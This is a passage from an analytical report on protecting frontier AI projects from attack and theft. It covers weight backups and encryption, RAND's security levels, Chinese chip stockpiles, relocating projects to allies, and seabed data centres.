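So even if the owner replaces no chips, the delay could be anywhere from under a year to several years, depending on whether AI research is limited mainly by the number of good researchers or by the number of experiments they can run. If experiments matter most, 10,000 brilliant researchers sharing 5,000 chips would spend much of their time waiting to run them, and the tenfold speed-up would end once the cluster was destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that a recursion would leave time for sabotage is plausible if the attacker can keep returning to destroy chips, but a single raid would have to be extraordinarily thorough.

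### Copying against secrecy

Each extra copy of the weights makes the model more likely to survive an attack but also more likely to be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each copy, a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each one, and each copy's fate is independent of the others. With n copies, the chance that all are destroyed is 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

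| Copies | Attacker destroys all | Thief steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 64% |

The survival figures are too optimistic because they assume that each copy is lost independently. The same administrators may manage all the copies with the same software, so a hacker who can erase one can erase the rest. A spy who obtains the list of storage sites can locate every copy on it. If there is a 10% chance of a single failure that destroys every copy, the chance of losing everything is 11% even with 20 copies. An owner gains more from one offline drive kept in a safe and managed by different people than from ten more copies in the same cloud.

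If the sites share the same weaknesses, so that a thief could break into all of them or none, the chance of a leak stays near 5% however many copies there are. But the added copies are often less secure than the original. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists less secure copies of sensitive data among 38 ways to steal a model, and notes that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

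Encryption makes backups much safer. A thief who takes an encrypted drive cannot read the weights without the key, so the owner can store many copies and guard only the key. The owner can split the key into five shares, any three of which restore it. If each share has a 10% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, again independently, the owner loses the key about 0.9% of the time and a thief obtains it about 0.1% of the time. Encryption helps less with the copies in use, because chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. The trade-off between loss and theft is therefore severe for a model running in many data centres, though mild for backups.

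### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts, sorts the protection of weights into five levels according to the attackers that each should stop:

- Security level 1 (SL1): amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
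- SL5: most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The levels measure protection against theft. RAND explicitly left out keeping a model available, and several of its measures make the weights less likely to survive an attack. At SL2 the developer gathers all copies onto a few closely monitored systems, which gives an attacker fewer targets to destroy. At SL5 the developer keeps weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, and puts security well ahead of availability. RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key at that level, so destroying the key would have the same effect as destroying the weights. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best hackers.

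In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Sella Nevo, who led that work, has since called for a national push to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to let them put it in place within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Important pieces are still missing, including AI chips that resist physical tampering and a reliable way to vet staff without government help.

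Unlike RAND's report, the draft standard includes availability among its aims. It allows several weight enclaves, the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models, but each must fit in one facility and have no direct network link to the others. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The standard sets no figure, but at half a megabit a second, stealing 2 TB would take about a year. The owner uses encrypted drives to move data too large for the capped connection.

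A courier can easily carry a finished model or a daily checkpoint between enclaves, so an owner can meet this standard and still have backups. Distributed training is harder, because even the 27-gigabyte updates that SparseLoCo would produce for a trillion-weight model would each take five days to leave through such a cap. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates on physical drives once a day. An owner may have to choose between dispersing the run to protect it from bombs and keeping the weights in one building to protect them from thieves.

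The cap also depends on a model's useful output being much smaller than its weights. The 10,000 AI researchers in the earlier example would write about 8 megabits of text a second, and a link fast enough to send all of it could carry the weights out in 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues would keep most of that text inside the enclave and let out only results or high-level plans.

### Whether theft removes the motive to attack

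A rival that can steal each new model may see no need to destroy the cluster. Delaney gives this as a reason to doubt that China would attack, because the United States may never gain a large lead if China can keep stealing weights deep into an intelligence explosion. On this view, poor security is stabilising, and an owner who reached SL5 would take away theft as the rival's alternative to force.

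Delaney also gives the counterargument that China may have too little compute to compete even with the same models. A country with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many copies of a stolen model and takes about ten times as long to train the next one. The theft closes the gap in model capability, but the gap starts to open again right away. China would have to keep stealing models to keep up, and an American lab might discover the leak at any time.

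Stolen know-how could narrow the gap for longer than stolen weights, because the thief can use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute, although the company's total spending on hardware was far larger than the reported cost of its final run. But they say a training method is of little use to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

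Stealing the leader's weights can even make an attack more attractive, because a rival that already has them might overtake the leader by bombing its cluster, as the Harrises' sources feared. Without the weights, the rival would only slow the leader down. Theft removes the motive to attack only if the thief has enough chips to keep up, and China's shortage of chips makes that doubtful for now.

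## Stockpiles of chips and chipmaking equipment

China is short of AI chips because the United States and its allies restrict what it can buy. Chinese companies have responded by buying heavily before each restriction takes effect. A stockpile can also keep a project running during a blockade or replace hardware destroyed in an attack.

In April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American-designed chips because the company had broken an earlier settlement. ZTE had no viable alternative, according to *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. American developers could also lose their supply, because most of their chips come from Taiwan, which China could blockade. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make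 high-end chips at home for this reason.

### What an owner can store

A chip factory uses lithography machines to print circuits on silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into dies. Packaging joins the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies that supply data quickly. The finished AI chip is called an accelerator. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that few companies supply the critical steps. Five toolmakers hold 80–85% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China.

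| Input | Main suppliers | How well it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other tools | ASML alone for the most advanced lithography, five firms for most of the rest | For years, but tools in use need servicing |
| Spare parts | The toolmakers and their suppliers | Mostly well, but the buyer has to guess what will break |
| Logic dies | TSMC for almost all advanced ones | Well, but each fits only certain chips |
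| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Well, but newer chips may not accept it |
| Packaging | TSMC for most frontier chips | Not at all, since it is a service, though its machines can be stored |
| Finished accelerators | Nvidia and, in China, Huawei | Ready to use, but newer chips soon outclass them |

Finished chips are the most useful reserve in a short crisis, and chipmaking tools are the most useful in a long one, because a factory can use them to keep producing chips. Dies and memory are useful only in the right combination. All of these are easier to protect than a running cluster because they need little power or cooling in storage. They can be kept in a small bunker, with little that satellites could detect.

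### China's purchases of tools

China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking tools in October 2023, nearly 80% more than a year earlier, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. The United States was tightening its export controls that month. Earlier in the year, companies had rushed to buy spare parts and materials before Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls, according to Pan in *Tech war*.

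The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from 2022 and equal to 39% of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. The total includes servicing and equipment for factories that were already expanding, so only part of it went toward stockpiling. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

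The clearest case of hoarding is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), reports that CXMT expected the United States to blacklist it and bought several years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024. As of September 2025, it still had not been blacklisted.

### Huawei's dies and memory

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips, in violation of export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights later took apart several Ascend 910C chips and found TSMC dies and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown confirms the origin of the parts but not how many Huawei had. Each 910C needs two logic dies, so if a fifth of the chips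 failed in packaging, 2.9 million dies would yield about 1.2 million working chips.

Memory turned out to be scarcer. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China bought abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in December 2024, after the United States announced export controls on the 2nd and before it began enforcing them on the 31st.

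Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this reserve in 2026. The 13 million stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, or 166 million, and that a fifth of its chips fail in packaging and waste their memory. On those assumptions, production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million or so would make 280,000 more 910Cs, which need 128 gigabytes each. Epoch AI also estimates that memory smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the reserve for another 150,000, but calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it rests on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors.

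In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million. Half of these use slower memory that Chinese factories already mass-produce, which makes them suitable for reading prompts but weaker at work that needs more bandwidth. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only about 320,000 chips use new Chinese or smuggled HBM. Huawei therefore kept production up as much by redesigning its chips as by drawing on its stockpile.

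Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million chips together have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year and only slightly more than the largest single site on record had in May 2026. Epoch AI attributes nearly 40% of that computing power to the 910Cs. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

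The largest known stock of finished chips meant for China built up by accident. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department set the terms in January, including independent testing and a limit of half the volume that goes to American customers. China then withheld approval for large-scale imports because it did not want to rely more on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

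An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Hong Kong stock would therefore provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what Huawei will add in 2026. Since the chips are already on Chinese territory, Beijing could probably bring them into the mainland quickly if it changed its mind.

The figure of 600,000 is uncertain, however. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $37,500 per chip, roughly the price implied by mainland server prices a year earlier, those sales would amount to only 64,000 chips. Unless the two sources overestimated the stock, most of it must have been sold in other quarters or not sold yet.

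The stock may not grow much further. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and other buyers had turned to intermediaries. By late October an eight-chip server cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

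Some banned chips also get through. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of Chinese models' published weights. Numerical patterns in the weights suggested that developers had trained the models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but such patterns can't show how many chips a developer has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier chips, of which 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners, so outsiders could miss a sizeable reserve.

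### How reserves age

Frontier training runs use about five times as much compute each year. If a reserve equals today's frontier run and the owner adds nothing to it, its size relative to the frontier after t years is

5^(−t)

If the computing power needed for the largest AI training run grows fivefold a year, a stockpile of chips sized for today's largest run would meet a fifth of the need after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. An owner who wanted to match the frontier in two years would therefore have to store 25 times what today's largest run needs. At recent rates of improvement, chips stored for two years would also need about twice as much power as new ones for the same work.

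A stockpile of chips loses less of its value if the owner has a fixed goal. Training methods keep improving, and at their historical pace, chips stockpiled for a year can train a model that would have required 2.8 times as many of them at the start. A state that wants a model good enough for a particular military task can therefore rely on old chips for longer than one that wants to lead the world in AI.

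The fivefold growth also depends on continued chip production. A war that closed TSMC's factories would slow frontier AI development for everyone, so existing stocks would keep their relative value. The United States would start with far more chips, but China would still have its own factories.

Stockpiled components can also become obsolete when newer chips cannot use them. Most of Huawei's stored Samsung memory is an older type that does not fit its newest HBM-based chip, the Ascend 950DT, so Epoch AI expects the company to use it to make more of the older 910Cs.

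Chip breakdowns matter less than obsolescence. Even if every unexpected failure in Meta's Llama 3 training run had ruined one of its 16,384 chips, the cluster would have lost only about 17% of them a year. A stockpile that receives no new chips falls 80% behind the frontier in the same time.

Chipmaking tools stay useful longer than chips, since a machine that can print 7-nanometre chips today can still print them in five years. But the House Select Committee on the CCP says factories depend on toolmakers for maintenance and cannot keep production lines commercially competitive without them. A government at war might accept uncompetitive lines that waste more wafers. It could also take parts from some machines to keep others running, which is a good reason to buy more machines than factories need.

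### Using a reserve after an attack

Spare chips shorten recovery only if chips are what the project is waiting for. The owner can work on the building, the power supply and the network at the same time as finding new chips, so

recovery time = longest of (chips, building, power, network) + installation

Suppose that new chips would take nine months to arrive, a new building 18 months and large transformers 24 months. Stockpiled chips would then save no time, because the project would have to wait 24 months for the transformers anyway. If the owner already had an empty hall with power, cooling and fibre, the same chips would save nine months.

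At Emirati prices, a spare gigawatt hall with power and cooling would cost roughly $10 billion, and the chips to fill it $20 billion. The owner could leave the hall empty and, after an attack, fill it with chips that had been earning money on commercial work. Yandex's move of its supercomputers suggests that this can work, if the company's account is accurate. A country that cannot buy replacement chips has more reason to keep some in storage, but it also needs the spare hall.

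Losing the factories is harder to prepare for. If a country's stock of AI chips normally doubles every year, keeping to that schedule through an interruption of t years takes a reserve of

S × (2^t − 1)

where S is the stock at the start. For one year, that means storing as many chips as the country already has in use, and for two years, three times as many. No country could afford that, so the government would have to choose which projects to supply. If one frontier project used a tenth of the country's chips and needed five times as many each year, taking chips from everyone else would keep it on schedule for about 17 months. The government could do this without any stockpile, but most of the country's other AI services would shut down.

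### Whether stockpiling is a sign of war

The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP warned the toolmakers that with enough equipment in reserve, China would feel "less constrained by the threat of American sanctions" and would threaten Taiwan. A reserve would reduce the harm to China from a blockade or an embargo whether or not China built it to prepare for a conflict, so a rival has some cause for concern.

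China's imports jumped just before controls took effect. This suggests a simple commercial motive, since any company that depended on the goods would have bought early. ZTE's experience had shown Chinese firms the risk of waiting. An analyst quoted by NBC DFW in 2024 also thought companies might be buying tools early in case Washington tightened its rules before the presidential election. But companies' motives are hard to separate from the government's, because state-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue that year.

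China's handling of the H200s is evidence that it is not preparing for an imminent war. A government that expected war soon would want 600,000 of the best available chips inside the country and in use. Beijing left them in Hong Kong and encouraged companies to use Chinese processors, which makes more sense if it is planning for a long rivalry.

Purchases with no commercial explanation would be more worrying. Examples include chips that stay in government warehouses while market prices triple and spare parts for far more machines than the factories have. Even then, a rival would need to know why the goods were idle. The Hong Kong chips could look like a strategic reserve to anyone who did not know that China was holding up their import.

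### Whether controls defeat themselves

The controls on memory prompted much of the buying that weakened them, because China had four weeks' notice. At 80% packaging yield, the seven million stacks that arrived in December 2024 would be enough for about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is nearly a year's supply, since Huawei produced roughly 800,000 Ascends in 2025. Chinese companies also stockpile chipmaking tools when US allies are slower to restrict them. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often follow Washington's restrictions six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies place rush orders with Japanese suppliers in the meantime.

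China would have bought many of the tools even without export controls. In 2015, years before the broad American restrictions, it set targets for making its own advanced lithography machines, and its factories needed foreign equipment in the meantime.

The controls still had a large effect once they were in force. Patel and colleagues estimated that China could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all its logic dies. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 1.5 million Ascends of all types, most with less computing power than a 910C. Patel and colleagues favour tighter controls, and their forecast assumes that Chinese factories could have expanded very quickly, but the gap between the estimates is too large to dismiss. The stockpile postponed the shortage by about two years.

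Stockpiled chipmaking equipment may weaken export controls for longer than stockpiled chips. Patel and colleagues' firm expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, partly with equipment it has already bought. Future controls would work better if allies introduced them on the same day and without notice, and if they also covered servicing and parts. But a Chinese company that rents chips in another country doesn't need a stockpile. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop this as well.

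## Moving a project to an ally or a third country

People tend to use "moving a project overseas" to mean any of four arrangements: renting chips abroad, building a data centre in another country, keeping backup copies there, or evacuating the project in a crisis. These take very different lengths of time and protect different things.

| Arrangement | What the owner needs abroad | Time to set up | What survives an attack at home |
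|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Land, power, chips and the host's permission | About two years or more | The ability to train and run models |
| Renting | Money and a landlord with chips to spare | Weeks or months | The same, for as long as the lease lasts |
| Backup copies | A small server room or a safe | Days | The files, but no chips to run them |
| Evacuation | Chips and power that are already there | Hours for files, months for chips | Whatever the owner got out in time |

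### What can travel

A project can copy its files, including a full training checkpoint, to another country within hours. Moving its staff takes longer because they need visas and homes, and a government may not want the few engineers who understand a training run to leave.

Moving a project's chips abroad is easier than finding somewhere to run them. A gigawatt supplies fewer than 8,000 racks of recent Nvidia chips, which weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, or roughly 10,000 tonnes in total. That is about 100 flights by a large cargo aircraft, each carrying some $200 million worth of chips. On arrival, the racks need a hall with a gigawatt of power and cooling, and hardly any country keeps one empty. The whole of Luxembourg, which hosts Estonia's government backups, uses less than a gigawatt of electricity on average.

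An owner who evacuates a project in the middle of a training run depends on the chips the host already has. If a 100-day run is half finished and the host's cluster is a tenth as fast, the remaining work takes 500 days instead of 50. A finished model is much easier to rescue, because it needs only a few dozen chips to run.

### Ukraine and Estonia

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of the public cloud, and the government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before Russia invaded. An early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a government data centre. Within ten weeks, more than 90 Ukrainian officials had worked with Microsoft to move many of the central government's most important systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe.

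Amazon's staff met Ukrainian officials on the day Russia invaded, and rugged storage devices reached Ukraine within three days. By the fourth month of the war, Ukrainian institutions had moved more than 10 petabytes of data to Amazon's cloud, according to the company's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022). That is 5,000 times the size of a trillion-weight model. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of the population, moved 270 applications off 3,500 servers in less than 45 days.

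Cloud storage protects data from physical attack only if customers keep copies elsewhere. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in 2022 that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud", according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022), but Iranian drones have since knocked out parts of Amazon's cloud in the Gulf. Amazon could not restore data that existed only at two of the damaged sites, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

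Ukraine's evacuation to the cloud clearly worked, although Microsoft and Amazon have an interest in praising the cloud. It was quick because the replacement servers were already running abroad. A large cloud company can replace PrivatBank's 3,500 ordinary servers with spare machines. Replacing the largest AI site of May 2026 would take about 95,000 servers with eight H100s each, and nobody has that many idle. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a government can keep its services running from abroad, but not that anyone could move frontier training.

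Estonia set up its "data embassy" in peacetime. It is a set of servers in Luxembourg that backs up ten essential state datasets, including the land registry, the population registry and court files, according to e-Estonia (2020). Luxembourg had state-owned data centres of a higher standard than any in Estonia.

An ordinary lease would have left Estonia's servers in Luxembourg open to the local police and courts. Estonia was unsure whether the Vienna Convention, which protects embassies, would cover servers, and it did not want to be the first to test this in court, an Estonian official explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The two countries therefore signed a separate agreement in 2017. The text in ComplexDiscovery's *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022) requires Luxembourg to provide premises in full working condition and to let Estonia's authorised representative in. Another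 article covers inviolability, the principle that keeps a host's officials out of an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not access the data, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. Monaco opened its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in 2021.

Such immunities bind the host but not an attacker. They would protect an AI project's backups from a search warrant. Encryption would protect the backups even if the host broke the agreement, though it gives less protection to a model in use. The host could also stop the project without entering the building, by cutting the power.

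### MiroHost's reserve

On 23 September 2026, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. Only about one client in twenty suffered, because the company had already paid to reserve enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker 2026, in a Scientific American article relayed by Interfax-Ukraine).

The company's founder, Oleksandr Olshansky, gave RBC-Ukraine slightly different figures the day after the attack. He said that about 95% of clients were unaffected, but also that only about 150 of his 20,000 to 25,000 clients, less than 1%, had failed to move or duplicate their systems. He added that some clients had a reserve but could not switch to it, which may explain part of the gap. By either figure, the company kept most of its business despite losing its building.

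The reserve was expensive because MiroHost had to roughly double its computing capacity. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that many cloud customers skip this kind of protection because it is expensive and technically difficult. For a frontier project, doubling capacity would cost $30 billion per gigawatt at the Emirati price, although the second site could earn money until the owner needed it. Websites are also much easier to move than a training run, because a hosting company can restart them one by one on whatever servers are free.

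### What a second country adds to deterrence

An attacker who wants to stop a project abroad has to strike a second country, and this can make the attack either more costly or less. What changes is R, the cost of retaliation that the attacker weighs against the benefit of stopping the project. Let R₀ be the cost of the owner's retaliation for a strike on its own soil, q the share of that retaliation the attacker would still expect if the site were abroad, and H the expected cost of whatever the host and its allies would do. Then

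R = q × R₀ + H

and the move strengthens deterrence only if H is greater than (1 − q) × R₀. This leaves out the host's air defences, which may be weaker than the owner's and so raise the attacker's chance of success.

Moving data centres to an ally clearly helps Ukraine. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, and the prospect of Ukrainian retaliation did not stop the September strikes. Ukraine retaliated by hitting five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). But a missile on a data centre in Poland would risk a war with NATO, which would harm Russia much more than Ukrainian retaliation.

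The United States, by contrast, may weaken deterrence by moving a project abroad. Suppose that an attacker expects only 60% as much American retaliation for a strike on a foreign campus as for one on a campus in Indiana. The host and its other allies would then have to threaten enough retaliation to make up the missing 40%, and few hosts could manage that. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that being on home soil gives most American and Chinese data centres some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A great power that moves its project abroad gives up part of that protection. It may also bring the project within reach of weaker enemies. Iran has no known missile that could hit Indiana, but its drones easily reached the Emirates.

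### A treaty ally as host

Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. It does not mention data centres, but a missile strike on one in Poland would be an attack on Poland, whoever owned the building. Each ally decides how to respond, however, because the article requires only "such action as it deems necessary".

Sabotage is harder to deter than a missile strike. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but the allies would decide case by case, and they are unlikely to go to war over an unexplained fire. On the day Russia struck the Kyiv data centres, a fire broke out near Warsaw at a ground station that supports Starlink satellite internet in Europe and Ukraine. Polish authorities were investigating possible Russian sabotage and had reached no conclusion, according to Realtid's *Datacenter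 är Rysslands nya mål i Ukraina*. An alliance gives an attacker a reason to choose covert methods over missiles, and the project's owner benefits from that shift only if the host is good at catching saboteurs.

Japan and South Korea have strong American security guarantees, but a project there would be within range of many more Chinese missiles than one in Canada or Norway. Any ally would take on a new risk by hosting a project that a nuclear power wanted to destroy. It might reasonably ask for access to the model or a say in how the owner used it, and a later government might ask the owner to leave.

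China and Russia have far fewer places to move a project. China's only formal treaty ally is North Korea, which is chronically short of electricity. Russia's partners Belarus, Iran and North Korea can offer little computing, and integrating Russian services with China's largely closed internet would be slow and complicated, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Moving abroad therefore mainly favours the United States and its friends, although the United States needs it least.

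### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates hosts American troops, but no treaty obliged the United States to defend it when it agreed to host the Stargate UAE campus in 2025. American companies are building the campus with G42, a firm controlled by the Emirati national security adviser. The companies wanted new capacity in a country with money and cheap energy and were not moving an existing project to safety, so the case is better evidence about what a host and an owner demand of each other than about relocation as a defence.

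In return for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that the Emirates would also align their national security rules with America's and guard against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those chips are a small part of what the first gigawatt needs. Licensing chips in batches gives Washington more control than a promise would, because it can withhold the next batch if the host changes sides, though recovering chips that had already arrived would be much harder.

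These terms deal with theft and disloyalty, but the war of 2026 showed that the campus was also at risk of military attack, and led the Emirates to start redesigning it. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

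Iran treated the host's ties to the United States as a reason to attack. The Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) argued that the Emirates had made themselves complicit by hosting American forces, which turned their large technology projects into targets. The newspaper is partisan, but an analysis from Georgia Tech also suggests that the March strikes may have been a symbolic attack on cooperation between the United States and the Gulf states. Since Iran was already at war with the United States, American protection could do little to deter it.

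The host might not defend the site. Gulf states have long shielded refineries and desalination plants from missiles, but Jesse Marks, quoted by Jones, asks whether they will extend the same air defences to data centres or treat them as commercial property. The owner may have little influence over that decision once interceptors run short. A remote project also needs a connection to its owner, and in October Iran's security chief threatened the Gulf's undersea cables as well as its data centres.

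### A host to both rivals

Malaysia has data centres that serve Chinese companies and others that American companies run, including some of each in the southern state of Johor. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips to train a model. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, far fewer than a frontier run uses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, while DeepSeek still trained in China.

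Unlike the Ukrainian and Estonian cases, these involve training. They show that a company can bring its data to foreign machines and start a run there. The companies went abroad to get Nvidia chips they could not buy in China, and neither report describes moving a run already under way. A government would also hesitate to put its most secret project in a building whose landlord and technicians it could not vet.

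In principle, a country that hosts both sides' machines should be an unattractive target. An attacker might destroy machines its own companies were using, or cut the power to them, and would make an enemy of a neutral state. This deterrent works only while each side has a lot to lose there. If the United States used its machines in Malaysia mostly to serve ordinary customers while China trained its best model there, the United States might accept the loss of its own machines.

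But either rival can stop a project in such a country without bombing it. In July 2025, after Washington had pressed its partners to stop chips from being diverted to China, Malaysia began to require permits for the export and transshipment of American AI chips. The American interim rule of November 2026 goes further by targeting the rentals themselves. China, Malaysia's largest trading partner, could also apply pressure. Renting abroad therefore protects a Chinese project from missiles but leaves it vulnerable to rule changes in Washington or Kuala Lumpur.

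### How a sudden transfer would look to a rival

A rival is unlikely to notice a copy of the weights crossing a border, but it would almost certainly notice a hundred cargo flights. It might also see engineers' families leaving or a parliament rushing through a change in the law. These signs are ambiguous. The owner may fear an attack, or may be planning one and want its project out of reach of retaliation. It may be about to start a dangerous training run, or it may have found cheaper electricity.

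Ukraine changed its data law while Russian troops were massed on its border, so its defensive motive was clear. If a state that was massing troops itself did the same, its rival would reasonably assume it was preparing to attack. A crisis between the two great powers would probably fall between these cases, with each side fearing the other, and flights carrying a project abroad would then be consistent with either defense or preparation for an attack.

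During a move, racks in crates at an airport are easier to destroy than racks in a defended hall, and they do no useful work. If the host's alliance would protect the new site once it opened, the rival also has a reason to strike before then. An evacuation could therefore halt the project for weeks or months and provoke the attack the owner was trying to avoid.

An owner can avoid most of this by setting up the foreign site in calm times and using it regularly. Estonia routinely backs up its datasets to Luxembourg, so another copy does not signal a crisis. A frontier project could do the same with its checkpoints. It could also keep a working cluster in the host country for commercial use and take it over if the home site were lost. The rival would then see nothing unusual when the owner began to fear an attack, but it would have had years to find the second site.

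## Computing under the sea, on ships and in orbit

A project sent abroad depends on its host country, but no country owns the open sea or outer space. Companies are putting computers in both, mostly to save on cooling and land or to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Either location protects a project only if a rival would struggle to find or hit the site, or would suffer serious consequences for attacking it.

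### On the seabed

An underwater data centre consists of sealed steel pods on the seabed, with a cable from the shore carrying power and data. Microsoft kept a pod of 864 servers 36 metres down off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, perhaps because the pod held dry nitrogen instead of air and nobody was inside to bump the cables. Microsoft closed the project in 2024 (Canakci, 2026, *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*).

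The Chinese company Highlander now runs two pods of about 400 servers each off Hainan and a larger, partly submerged site near Shanghai. Accounts of the Shanghai site differ. *China's "World's First" Underwater Data Centre Begins Operations* describes a completed expansion to 24 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) says the site was running at only 2.3 MW in May 2026. Even 24 MW is about 2% of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

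Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could hide a much larger cluster, of 100,000 H100-equivalents, from the inspectors of an AI treaty. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. The chips alone would draw 70 MW, and servers, switches and newer chips could bring the total to 150–200 MW. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater would remove the heat. The cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Outsiders have not yet verified a fully submerged pod with that much power.

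The main obstacle is maintaining the network. Technicians at a large cluster constantly unplug and reseat connectors, clean dust off fibres and swap failed parts. Teague and colleagues cite the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 chips. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, or about 4,700 in a 100-day run. If each interruption permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would lose 38% of its chips by the end.

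That is a worst case, because a restart clears many faults. Microsoft's lower failure rate would cut the loss to about 5%, but its pod had no GPUs, and nitrogen does not prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install many spare links and chips, though that would be expensive and slow. It could also treat each pod as a separate site and use low-communication training, so that a fault stopped one pod instead of the whole run. The five-month run would then take about eleven months, by the earlier rough estimate for 76 sites.

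### Finding and hitting a seabed cluster

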